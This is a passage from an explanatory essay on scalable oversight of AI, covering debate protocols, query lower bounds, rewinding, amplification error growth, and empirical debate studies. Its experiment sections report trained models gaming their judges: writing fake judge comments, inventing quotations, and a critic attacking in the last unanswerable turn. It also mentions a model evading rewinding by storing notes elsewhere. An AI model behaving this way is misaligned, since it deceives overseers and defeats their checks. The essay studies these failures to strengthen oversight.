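Her answers to the subclaims imply the wrong answer to the main claim. Reversing her answers to those in *B* would make them all correct, and the agreed rule would then give the correct answer to the main claim. So *B* is a sensitive block, and its weights add up to at least 1.

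The weights of all the subclaims add up to at most ρ. Bob therefore picks a subclaim from *B* with a probability of at least 1/ρ. If he does, Alice has to defend another false claim at the next level, and the same reasoning applies. It applies however she chooses her next argument, because the bound holds for every argument that passes the checks. After *d* levels, the chance that she is still defending a false claim is at least

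(1/ρ) × (1/ρ) × … × (1/ρ) = ρ^−*d*.

The judge then finds that her answer is wrong. If she fails one of the checks along the way, she loses sooner.

Bob only needs to understand how the conclusion depends on her answers, not to know which of them are false.

If each claim splits into 99 subclaims and the splitting goes three levels deep, there are 99³ = 970,299 questions at the bottom. When every step is a two-thirds majority with ρ of about 4, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim in each debate, and at least a 99% chance of catching it within 293 debates. When every step is a conjunction, he is guaranteed only a 1 in 970,299 chance per debate. Guaranteeing 99% would then take about 4.5 million debates, so it would be quicker to check every question.

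An honest Alice never loses, so a single defeat shows that her claim was wrong or her argument was too sensitive. But to play this way, she must have an argument whose sensitivity is below the limit at every level, and she must be able to answer every subclaim correctly.

Even for stable arguments, Bob's guaranteed chance per debate shrinks quickly with depth. With ρ = 4 and ten levels, it is about one in a million. This is still far better than searching the whole tree, which would have about 9 × 10¹⁹ questions at the bottom.

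The new protocol gives a stronger guarantee than prover-estimator debate in two ways. First, it holds for each question, whereas the earlier guarantee holds on average over many questions. A model trained under the earlier rules could be honest on nearly all questions and still lie about the one that matters most to its users. Second, honest play is a dominant strategy, so it works whatever the opponent does. In prover-estimator debate, the right estimates for Bob depend on how Alice plays. Its equilibrium is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then finds the best reply. If Alice's strategy changes during training, Bob may have to start learning again. Li and colleagues expect training to be more stable when each debater has one strategy that always works.

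### Why other rules can't do much better

Suppose a million features are all true, and a checker who has to confirm this asks about only 100,000 of them, one at a time. However the checker chooses them, and whatever Alice says, at least one feature has at most a 10% chance of being asked about.

If that feature is false instead, the correct answer changes from yes to no. But a dishonest Alice can say exactly what the honest Alice said before, so the checker sees a difference only by asking about that feature. The chance of a yes verdict therefore changes by at most 10 percentage points. A checker who is right 99% of the time in both cases would have to say yes at least 99% of the time in the first and at most 1% in the second, a difference of at least 98 points. That requires asking about at least 980,000 features.

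Li and colleagues prove the same for any tree of subclaims. If the sensitivity at every split is at least ρ when people's answers are as they should be, a checker who is wrong with probability at most ε, for ε below one half, needs

*m* ≥ (1 − 2ε)ρ^*d*

queries. Their own protocol comes close to this limit, so no other protocol can do much better on the same tree.

The bound depends on three assumptions. The first is that all the questions at the bottom of the tree are different. If a million subclaims reduced to the same question, one query would settle them all. The second is that human judgment is a black box, so the only way to learn about it is to ask. The third is that Bob is an honest helper working with the judge. He sees the whole tree, but every question he asks counts towards *m*, including those he answers by predicting what people would say.

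This last assumption explains why the result doesn't contradict halving, which lets the judge settle a conjunction of about a million features by reading only 21 bits. In halving, the judge's helper already knows where the false feature is, and the 21 bits don't include the work of finding it. Doubly-efficient debate likewise needs only one query by the judge, but the debaters must work through the whole argument. The bound on *m* covers everyone on the honest side, so it limits the honest debater's effort as well as human labour.

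Checking an unstructured conjunction of K features without knowing where the false one is therefore takes about K queries, however Alice arranges the features. If she lists a million features in one step, ρ is a million. If she groups them into 1,000 groups of 1,000, ρ is 1,000 at each of two levels. If she splits them in half twenty times, ρ is 2 at each level, but the product across levels is 2²⁰, still about a million.

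Li and colleagues see two possible ways past this limit. Bob might make better use of his ability to solve the same problems as Alice, for example by exploiting her computational limits. Or theorists might find a way to avoid treating human judgment as a complete black box.

### Why the proofs must hold for any oracle

The theorems above hold whatever the oracle's answers are, which complexity theorists describe by saying that the theorems relativise. Results about human judgment must also relativise, because nobody has the code for human judgment.

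The proof that a single untrusted prover can convince a judge of anything in PSPACE doesn't relativise. It turns logic into arithmetic, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "*x* and *y*" becomes *xy*, and "*x* or *y*" becomes 1 − (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*). The judge then tries other values, such as *x* = 5 and *y* = 7. If the prover has lied about a formula, the false and true versions will almost certainly give different numbers at a random point, so one test can replace a huge number of separate checks.

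But suppose one step of the calculation is to ask a person whether a clause is fair. The computer represents that question as a string of zeros and ones. The judge would need the person's answer to a string in which one of the bits is 5, which doesn't correspond to any question. Debate avoids this problem because it always ends with an ordinary question that a person can answer.

Debate assumes that one of two equally able models is honest. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) looked for a way to check a single model without that assumption, while still allowing the calculation to consult people. They cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that this is impossible in general. If the result depends on every answer people give being right, the judge has to check every answer.

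They therefore restrict the method to robust computations. A computation is ε-robust if its result stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. One of their protocols works as follows:

1. The model carries out the computation and records every question to people, with the answer it expects.
2. It sends the judge a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record, which prevents it from changing the record later.
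3. It proves, with standard cryptographic methods, that the recorded answers lead to the result it claims. This step doesn't require anyone to consult people.
4. The judge picks 2/ε entries at random, and the model reveals them. The judge puts those questions to people and compares the answers.

If ε is 0.05, the judge checks 40 entries. When more than 5% of the entries are wrong, all 40 pass only about 13% of the time, and the judge can repeat the procedure to lower this risk. When fewer are wrong, the result is still right because the computation is robust to that many errors.

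A conjunction of true features fails the condition, because one wrong answer among K changes the result. For a million features, ε would have to be below one in a million, and the judge would check more than two million, which is more entries than exist.

Every ε-robust computation has a sensitivity of at most 1/ε, but some arguments have low sensitivity without being robust. The example with genuine data and 98 reanalyses has a ρ of only 3, yet a single wrong answer about the data would reverse the conclusion. Bob can catch this error by checking the data often, whereas a judge who samples entries uniformly would usually miss it. However, the method of Chen and colleagues needs no honest opponent, though it requires the judge to have exact instructions for the computation in advance. Li and colleagues instead let Alice choose how to split each claim as she goes.

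Chen and colleagues also give a protocol for oracles that follow a simple enough algebraic formula. It needs only one query and doesn't require robust arguments. Any database can be extended into such an oracle, so the method might help check claims about the contents of the web. It can't be applied to people's opinions unless someone finds a formula of this kind that describes them.

### Rewinding the model

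A judge who controls the computer on which a model runs can return the model to an earlier state. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses this ability in place of the fingerprint. After the model has computed its record, the judge saves the model's state, asks for one entry, restores the saved state, and asks for another. The restored state contains no trace of the first question, so the model can't adjust its second answer to fit its first.

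This makes the proof independent of cryptographic assumptions. Guan and colleagues question whether relying on such assumptions is prudent while AI is bringing them under increasing scrutiny. However, the guarantee fails if the model can store information somewhere that the judge doesn't rewind, for example if it is an AI agent that can leave notes for itself on another computer.

They tested the protocol on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their oracle was a small classifier that predicts the digit from six pixels of an image, with 59.4% accuracy. For each image, the computation ran the classifier on many random six-pixel views and output whether most of them favoured a given digit. The number of views ranged from 2⁸ (256) to 2²⁶ (about 67 million).

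The judge needed a median of about 76 queries, and this number hardly changed with the size of the computation. The largest computation made 840,000 times as many. The number of queries the judge needs depends on how clear the majority is, not on how many views there are. In a typical case, reversing the result would have required changing about 31% of the classifier's answers. If that many answers in the record were false, 77 random checks would miss all of them less than once in two trillion attempts.

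The experiment shows that the protocol runs at this scale, but not that the task required it. Guan and colleagues chose 50 images for which the majority was clear. They point out that the judge could have estimated the majority by sampling about as many views without a model's help. The protocol becomes useful when a computation uses the answers in a more complicated way, such as to decide what to ask next. The model also did about 60 times as much work as the computation alone.

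### Which questions robust arguments leave out

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement because people make mistakes, and a result that a few wrong answers could reverse would not mean much. Li and colleagues similarly recommend being suspicious of an argument that combines many fuzzy judgments and fails if any of them is wrong. Scientists do something similar when they combine the results of many studies and check whether leaving out any one of them would change the conclusion.

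This is a good reason to distrust a long chain of uncertain judgments. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks that depend on such chains robust through redundancy, for example by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. Early work on prover-estimator debate used the same idea, with several independent pieces of evidence for each judgment.

This kind of redundancy corrects random mistakes, but it doesn't make a conjunction less sensitive. Suppose Alice supports each of K clauses with 99 pieces of evidence, and a clause counts as sound if at least 50 of them hold up. To hide one bad clause, she has to misstate 50 pieces of evidence about it. Bob doesn't know which clause is bad, so he is no more likely to find it than before. In fact, ρ rises from K to about 1.98K, because half of the evidence about the bad clause may still look fine when he checks it.

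More opinions also don't help if everyone makes the same mistake. A commenter asked what would happen if people always found negative claims less believable than positive ones. Irving answered that such a bias can make the full examination unsafe even before anyone uses debate to shorten it. The independence of evidence is also hard to establish, because asking the judge about each piece doesn't reveal whether the pieces could all be wrong for the same reason.

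Evidence that bears on the whole conclusion is more useful. Suppose Alice wants to show that a program works. She could argue that each of its 10,000 lines is correct, which is a conjunction. Or she could supply 100 tests of the whole program, most of which would fail if it had a serious bug. If she claims that all 100 passed, and a program with a serious bug would fail at least 50, then ρ is 2. But the tests are unlikely to catch a bug that appears only on one rare input.

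Some questions are sensitive to small errors whatever argument Alice chooses. If one clause can ruin the client, the contract's safety depends on every clause. The client has good reason to ask whether the contract is safe, and a rule against sensitive arguments doesn't remove the risk. A stable argument would need some reason to think that the clauses are sound together, such as their coming from a standard template that lawyers have used many times. But that reason doesn't cover a clause that somebody added by hand.

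A computer can check every step of a fully formal mathematical proof without consulting anyone, so such proofs aren't subject to the limits on black-box judgment. Those limits still apply when a person has to judge whether each step of an informal argument follows.

Nobody knows how many of the questions people care about have stable arguments. Barnes thought that counterexamples were easy to find but might be rare. She also allowed that the honest debaters in her experiments might have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. She also hoped for a protocol that could detect whether the debaters would recognise a flaw if there were one. Someone who understands a proof can often see quickly that a proposed lemma is false, even if the written proof is long and depends on every step. In the factoring debate, nobody has that kind of understanding of where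 the factors are. A protocol that could detect this difference would let the judge trust some long arguments that are sensitive to small errors.

Pfau suggested a way to study how often stable arguments exist. Two debaters see a textbook's proof of a theorem, which the judge can't see, and argue about whether it uses another specific theorem. The dishonest debater can present a different proof that is also correct, so checking the steps won't show which proof is in the textbook. The honest debater has to explain why one proof is the more natural choice for a textbook, and Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence for that would look like.

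## What experiments with limited judges show

In experiments, debate has helped judges most reliably when the debaters could see something the judge couldn't, such as the text a question was about. When judges could see everything but lacked skill, debate helped some a lot and others not at all. Debaters who trained against a fixed judge gave more accurate answers, but often also learned to manipulate the judge. Nearly all the questions depended on a few facts or a single mistake, so we can't learn much from these experiments about how large a conjunction a real judge could settle.

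### Four pixels of a picture

Irving and colleagues ran the first experiment in 2018, using MNIST's handwritten digits. The judge was a small classifier that saw only four or six pixels of each picture. The debaters saw the whole picture and took turns revealing pixels to the judge. With random pixels, the judge named the right digit 48.2% of the time from four pixels and 59.4% from six. When the debaters chose the pixels, its accuracy rose to 85.2% and 88.9%.

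This is almost exactly feature debate. The pixels are the features, the debaters can't misstate them, and the judge ignores the debaters' reasons for choosing them. But the experiment doesn't show that the judge needed two debaters, because one helper who picked informative pixels might have done as well.

*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* compared debate in 2026 with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. The judge saw four cells from a grid of 36. The consultant named a digit (or a type of object, in other sets of pictures) and revealed all four cells. In debate, an opponent revealed two of the four.

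When the judge had learned only from random cells, the consultant could fool it. The harder the consultant searched for persuasive cells, the less often the judge named the right answer, with losses of 3 to 23 percentage points across six sets of pictures. Debate prevented most of this loss and, at full strength, beat consultancy by 5 to 23 points. But it never did more than three points better than a much simpler method, averaging the judge's verdicts over every possible choice of four cells. The opponent seems to have kept misleading cells out of the debate without helping the judge work anything out.

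Debate lost its advantage once the judge trained on the games themselves and knew which answer the first player was defending. On MNIST, this judge reached 94.4% with a consultant and at most 94.1% with debate.

A judge that didn't know which digit the first player was defending learned something from the debaters' motives. It was right 92.3% of the time when it knew who had revealed each cell, and 87.0% of the time when it saw the same cells without knowing this. It may have used this information mainly to guess the first player's digit.

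Arguments can't add much to a task like this, because a judge with unlimited computing power could work out for itself everything there is to say about four cells. Arguments should be more useful to a judge who can see the whole problem but can't do enough computation to solve it.

### Hidden text

Many of the experiments from 2022 to 2024 used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debates of one or two turns did not help human judges. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested longer debates between people who had read the passage and could show the judge short quotes from it. The judges, who had not read the passage, were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. In 2024, Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters. Model judges were right 76% of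 the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without help.

The debaters show the judge quotes from the story, much as debaters in the MNIST debates show pixels. The answer to a question about a story usually depends on a few passages, and the debaters can show all of them in the time available. Kovařík and Carey's theory predicts that debate will work in this case. Michael and colleagues acknowledged that on other questions, the best arguments on both sides might be too complex for the judge, leaving a stalemate.

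Consultancy was also a weak baseline in these studies. The consultant had to defend a wrong answer half the time, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many human errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. A model that could choose its own answer might mislead the judge less often. Khan's model judge was also too trusting. Julian Michael said in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the judge believed a lone adviser about 90% of the time.

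### Judges who see everything but lack skill

Debate helps less consistently when the judge can read the whole problem. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024) tested debate on mathematics, coding and logic, and found that it did not consistently beat a judge answering alone.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps a limited judge, using 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. One model proposed an answer and argued for it, a critic agreed or disagreed, and the judge decided whether the answer was correct. Consultancy had no critic, but the proposer still chose its own answer, so no model had to defend a claim it considered false.

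The table shows the gain from debate in macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers. The last column shows how often the judge did its own checking when it reached a correct verdict.

| Debater and judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Gain over consultancy | Judge checks: consultancy, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | 14.0 | 99%, 98% |
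| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5%, 12.5% | 14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5%, 28.8% | 15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | 1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

In the first three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the last two, the critic was no better, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of testing it. This explanation is tentative because there were only five pairs. The size of the gain also depends on the judge's instructions, and simpler ones cut the first gain from 14.0 to 7.3. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), the same team added mathematics problems and reported that the judge needs a minimum level of ability.

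The programming problems are conjunction questions, because a program must give the right output for every allowed input. The judge only has to check the one bad input that the critic names. This may explain why debate mainly helped judges reject wrong answers, and why the critic's first statement was enough. Adding rebuttals changed at most 6% of verdicts in the pairs where debate helped. So the experiment supports using a single challenge, but it doesn't test the long exchange that lets debate reach PSPACE. The result also depends on the critic finding the bad input, which an obfuscated argument prevents.

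### Judges who start with the wrong belief

Irving and colleagues worried that judges might keep their prior beliefs whatever the debaters told them. In 2025, Rahman and colleagues tested this with disputed claims about COVID-19 and climate change, and found that debate improved people's accuracy more than a single adviser did.

Carro and colleagues used less familiar topics, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, and each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. Human accuracy rose after a debate, which is encouraging, but the comparison with consultancy is less reliable. The study had 507 participants in five conditions, about a hundred in each. Final accuracy differed by only nine points between debate and consultancy, which could easily arise by chance in groups of this size. The debate group also started ten points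 lower, so it had more room to improve.

Combining several people's verdicts worked better than relying on one person's. When Carro and colleagues gave more weight to confident judges, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting the judges discuss the debate among themselves did not improve accuracy. Individual judges were right 61.3% of the time overall, but 74.0% when they rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100.

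Language models benefited less consistently from debate. GPT-5.2 improved, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be due to chance, and the small model Gemma 3 4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The researchers also instructed some models to hold a false belief about the topic. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2%, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%. These results are hard to interpret because a model that keeps a belief it was told to hold may just be following instructions.

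Help from an AI can also make people worse at catching its mistakes when nobody argues against it. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, many of them about whether an AI system had behaved safely. On questions that Claude Sonnet got wrong, groups of three people were right 36.7% of the time without help, but only 20.6% of the time when they saw up to three candidate answers from the model, with a reason for each. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, because they also made fewer mistakes where the model was right.

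### A wider gap between judge and debater

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes as the overseer falls further behind. They gave each model one rating as a judge and another as a debater, using the Elo system from chess. If the judge's rating is *J* and the debater's is *D*, the judge should win with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*D* − *J*)/400)).

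With equal ratings, this is 1/2. If the debater is 400 points ahead, it is 1/11, or about 9%.

They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but no better at misleading a judge. Two other sets gave similar results, while on a fourth neither rating changed much with ability. These results are encouraging for debate because they suggest that a skilled judge can withstand a more capable debater.

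Engels and colleagues estimated that debate would succeed 51.7% of the time at a gap of 400 points in general ability. This estimate allows for several stages of oversight, in which each model that passes helps to oversee a stronger one. The estimates for three other forms of oversight, including a search for hidden sabotage in code, were only 9% to 14%. Debate's result is less impressive than this comparison suggests, because a judge who tossed a coin between two debaters would be right half the time.

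The models date from early 2025 or before, and they differ in ability rather than in argument length. Most TruthfulQA questions need only a short explanation. A stronger debater might gain much more from its ability if it could hide a mistake in an argument thousands of steps long.

### Debaters who train to win

Debate is meant to be a training method, so it matters what models learn when they try to win. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported that the judge's accuracy on questions about text hidden from it rose by four percentage points after debate training. More recent experiments train models to solve problems the judge can see.

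Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics. The model played two roles, writing a solution as Alice and criticising it as Bob. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether Alice's final answer was correct and stayed the same throughout training. It gave eight verdicts on each solution, and each role's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour. If six favoured Alice, she received 0.75 and Bob 0.25.

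Without Bob, Alice soon learned to exploit the judge. She wrote fake comments from the judge or an opponent, and by 30% of the way through training about 90% of her solutions contained them. Her rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, her accuracy stayed near its peak. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. The two-point gain is small, but avoiding the later decline matters more because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

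The team then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. Alice now exploited it faster, even with Bob there. Allowing her a rebuttal brought her accuracy almost back to its level in debates with the normal judge, which had gained nothing from rebuttals. This is some of the best evidence that a more limited judge can benefit from more rounds of debate, as the theory suggests.

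The debaters' behaviour was less encouraging. In early runs with no word limit, Bob wrote very long criticisms and won almost every debate, so Kenton and colleagues had to limit him to 150 words. In front of the weakened judge, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution, and she replied with accusations and capital letters. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to manipulate the judge unless the rules restrain them.

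Bob improved only slowly when the team rewarded him for persuading the judge of the truth. He could learn to tell good solutions from bad ones, so ignorance was not the main obstacle. This is a problem for the claim that lies are harder to tell than to refute, because a debater who can recognise the truth may still fail to convince the judge of it.

The rules also left out part of what makes debate powerful in theory. In cross-examination, showing that one step is wrong settles the debate. Here, the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right. A solution with a mistake in it can still reach the right answer, so the judge might have had to solve the whole problem itself.

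*Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) reports similarly mixed results on easier mathematics problems. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, and the judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. Solutions became more accurate with debate than with consultancy, though the comparison rests on one training run per method. Meanwhile, the critic learned to condemn every solution harshly, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In the longer version, the critic first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in the final turn, when nobody could reply.

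Wells and colleagues blame rules that always reward the critic for a rejection and let it speak last. The last speaker may also have an advantage in Kovařík and Carey's model. The proposer kept improving anyway, perhaps because better solutions had a better chance of being accepted. That improvement may be enough if users only want the solution, but not if they also rely on the judge's verdict.

*Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) tested a substitute for training that uses less compute, in which a model writes several arguments and keeps the one most likely to win. According to Kenton and colleagues, adding a critic improved accuracy in this experiment, but making the critic better at winning improved it little further.

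### Prover-estimator debate with small models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play prover-estimator debate on QuALITY questions. The prover split each answer into subclaims for the estimator to rate, and larger models checked the claims at the end. The main experiment used a model with one billion parameters, and two others used models with three and eight billion.

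Neither player learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and the prover hardly changed its behaviour. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the estimator put almost every probability near one half, even though it could read the passage. The prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support.

Guan and Hou conclude that the theory's incentives don't match what this kind of training can teach, and that the problem is not just scale. Their evidence doesn't establish this. All the models were small, and the main schedule updated the prover only once every five rounds, or about 20 times in 100 rounds. The debates were also too shallow to contain obfuscated arguments. The models did not become good estimators in the experiment, but the theorem guarantees only that a good estimator exists.

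### Counting what the judge reads

The theory predicts that a judge needs to read only about log₂ *K* bits to settle a conjunction of K features. *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* describes an experiment that comes closer than most to testing this, because it counts the facts the judge can check. The debaters, copies of Llama 3.3 70B, argued about 106 questions on three invented worlds. They had a page-long description of each world, while the judge could only ask another model yes-or-no questions about it. Each question was debated three times, for 318 debates in all, except that only 39 debates tested a budget of 20 yes-or-no questions.

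| Questions the judge may ask | Dishonest debater wins, 70B judge | Dishonest debater wins, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

Both judges did worse when they could check a few facts. Sometimes the judge checked a true statement by the honest debater and got the wrong answer. For example, one check was whether an official body had paid a penalty "without dispute". The description mentioned the payment but not whether it was disputed, and the answering model returned "no". Other times, the judge confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and trusted that debater more as a result. The smaller judge usually failed in this second way.

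In the theoretical protocols, the debaters first narrow their dispute to one point that decides the debate, and the judge checks that point with a reliable source. Here, the judge had to choose what to check after reading six general statements. The result therefore shows how much the theory relies on the debaters to direct the judge's attention, but doesn't contradict the theory. Another reason for caution is that the false answers were probably easy to spot, since the larger judge could pick the honest debater 98% of the time without any questions or knowledge of the world.

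In most of the other experiments, the judge also sees the whole exchange and gives one overall verdict. Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, chose this format because it should be less brittle than making the verdict depend on a single point. He accepted that some questions could then take an extreme amount of work to settle, and that others could be impossible to settle.

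A long conjunction is probably one of those questions. To test the logarithmic prediction, researchers would have to ask the same kind of question at very different sizes, under rules that make the debaters narrow their dispute. They could use contracts with a thousand clauses and contracts with a million, some sound and some with a single bad clause. If real debaters can do what the theory requires, the judge should need to read only about ten more bits for the longer contracts.

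## How iterated amplification works and which questions it reaches

Iterated amplification can settle a conjunction of 2^k features with k rounds of training, and debate can settle a conjunction of the same size with k halvings. In a debate, the honest side must already know where a false feature is. Amplification doesn't require anyone to know this at the start, because it builds up that knowledge from single features. However, it relies on a very large number of intermediate answers being right.

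### The training loop

Christiano and colleagues begin with a human overseer, H, and a model, X, that answers at random. They then repeat four steps:

1. H receives a question, such as which of two designs for a city's transit system is better.
2. H asks X a series of subquestions. Which design costs less? Which routes would each serve badly? What could go wrong?
3. H combines X's answers into an answer to the original question.
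4. Training adjusts X to give that answer directly, without subquestions.

The first three steps are the amplification, and the fourth is the distillation. In the notation of *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, where A[n] is the model after n rounds, the loop is

A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n])).

At first X's answers are useless, so H answers the easiest questions alone and X learns to copy those answers. H can then leave the easiest questions to X and answer slightly harder ones, which X also learns to answer.

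The 2018 version runs four processes at the same time rather than in separate rounds. The first records how H splits questions and combines answers. The second trains another model, H′, to imitate H in doing this. The third uses H′ and X together to answer many more questions, and the fourth trains X on those answers. H′ saves human time because it only has to learn to split questions and combine answers, which is easier than learning to answer whole questions. The training of H′ has to continue throughout because, as X improves, it gives answers unlike any H has seen.

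The loop resembles the training of AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero's network learns from a search, and the search improves as the network does. But the rules of Go determine who won, whereas amplification has no outside measure of success. If H thinks a shorter bus ride is worth a higher fare, that judgment affects training only through how H combines the answers about rides and fares.

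For the loop to work, X must train on the subquestions H will ask as well as on the questions people care about. H and several copies of X must also do better together than one copy does alone. Christiano and colleagues say that even a 10% improvement from using ten copies would provide a useful training signal. They point out that human organisations often outperform individuals, and that copies of a model should be easier to organise because they have no office politics and can work in sequence on tasks that people couldn't divide up and do in parallel.

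### Splitting the conjunction

Suppose H has to say whether 1,048,576 features are all true, and can check any single feature directly. After the first round of training, X can answer for any pair of features. After the second, it can answer for four, because H asks X about two pairs and says yes if both answers are yes. Each round doubles the number of features X can answer for, so ten rounds cover 1,024 features and twenty cover all 1,048,576.

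H never has to combine more than two answers. Without training, somebody would have to work through all 2,097,151 nodes in the full tree of questions. Training lets X give H two answers that replace all the work below the first split.

The trained model doesn't have to split the question. In the version by Christiano and colleagues, X can see all the material a question is about, while H looks only at small pieces. X might therefore learn to go through the list looking for a false feature. The purpose of splitting is to produce correct answers for training, and X may find a faster way to reach them.

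A debate on the same question follows only one path through this tree. In amplification nobody picks a path, so when all the features are true, every node has to give the right answer.

Debate can also be much shallower than amplification. In Irving and colleagues' vacation example, if a person can compare two destinations, a debate needs only two statements. Alice names a destination, and Bob names a better one if he can. Amplification has to compare destinations in pairs, then compare the winners, and so on, which takes ten levels for 1,024 destinations, because X learns to answer H's subquestions and H doesn't know which comparison matters. Irving and colleagues note that debate's advantage disappears if a second model learns to choose the subquestions most likely to expose a mistake, but that makes amplification more like debate.

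The limit on conjunctions also applies to amplification. Each copy of H has to learn from its question which feature to check. If a copy can take in only N bits in total, the copies together can reach only about 2^N different features, roughly the same limit as in debate. Amplification also doesn't reduce the queries needed when the features follow no pattern, because Li and colleagues' lower bound still applies.

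### HCH, the ideal limit

Christiano's *Humans consulting HCH* describes what amplification would produce if every distillation were perfect and the rounds never stopped. In its example, a man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. HCH stands for "humans consulting HCH".

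Training can only approach HCH. A commenter on the post defined it as the limit of a series of learned predictors, each trained on the one before, and pointed out that reaching the limit would take infinitely many training steps. But some questions need only a few steps. For example, twenty levels give the right answer for the conjunction of 1,048,576 features, and further levels don't change it.

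For other questions, the definition doesn't determine what HCH would answer. Suppose Hugh works out 100 + 100 by asking for 2 × 100, and works out 2 × 100 by asking for 100 + 100. A machine that answers 200 to both questions is consistent with how Hugh behaves, but so is one that answers 150 to both. To avoid this, the subquestions have to become simpler until Hugh can answer them alone. This is easy for blocks of features or sums, but in a discussion of economic policy it may be unclear which of two questions is simpler.

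### How errors grow

Real distillation is imperfect. Let δ be an upper limit on the chance that a newly trained model gives a different answer from the one it was meant to learn, and let e_k be the chance that the model is wrong about a block of 2^k features. To answer for such a block, H relies on two answers from the previous round, either of which may be wrong, and training then adds its own error:

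e_k ≤ 2e_(k−1) + δ.

If H makes no mistakes about single features, e₀ is 0. The next limits are δ, 3δ and 7δ, and in general

e_k ≤ (2^k − 1)δ.

With δ = 0.0001 and ten rounds, the limit on the error rate is about 0.10, so the model is right about 1,024 features at least 90% of the time. With δ = 0.001, the limit is above 1 and guarantees nothing. The real error rate can come close to the limit. If mistakes are independent and all 1,024 features are true, the final answer is wrong about 64% of the time when δ = 0.001. Keeping the limit near 10% for 1,048,576 features requires a δ of about one in ten million.

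Christiano and colleagues saw a mild form of this in their experiments, where amplified answers at each depth were slightly less accurate than the model's own answers one level down.

The conjunction again puts the side arguing for yes at a disadvantage. If one feature is false, the correct answer is no, so a mistake about any block that doesn't contain that feature is harmless. Only mistakes about the twenty blocks that contain it matter, so the chance of missing the false feature is at most 20δ.

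H can use this asymmetry by asking X, for each half, to name a false feature or say that there is none. If X names one, H checks it, so H doesn't pass on a false alarm. The error is then at most kδ whether or not the features are all true. With twenty rounds and a δ of 0.001, that bound is 2%. The idea of pointing to one thing that the judge can check comes from debate and, as in debate, it doesn't help with XOR.

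### Repair by voting

A more general repair is to train several models on the same amplified answers and take a majority vote. Suppose there are three models, and each fails independently to learn a given answer with probability δ. The vote goes wrong only if at least two of them fail, which has a probability of at most 3δ². The limit after k rounds becomes

(2^k − 1) × 3δ².

With δ = 0.001 and ten rounds, using three models instead of one lowers the limit on the error from a useless 1.02 to 0.003. Three models are not enough for twenty rounds, but five lower the limit to about 0.01. The limit still doubles with every round, but each extra pair of models makes it hundreds of times smaller.

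This depends on the models making different mistakes. Voting among copies of a model that always gives the same answer to the same question doesn't reduce error. Separately trained models may also share mistakes, because they learned from similar data. If one mistake in ten is common to all the models, a δ of 0.001 leaves a shared error of 0.0001 per round, which adding voters can't remove. After ten rounds, the limit is back at about 10%.

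Voting makes errors more common on questions that the models usually get wrong. If each of three models is independently wrong 60% of the time, the majority is wrong about 65% of the time.

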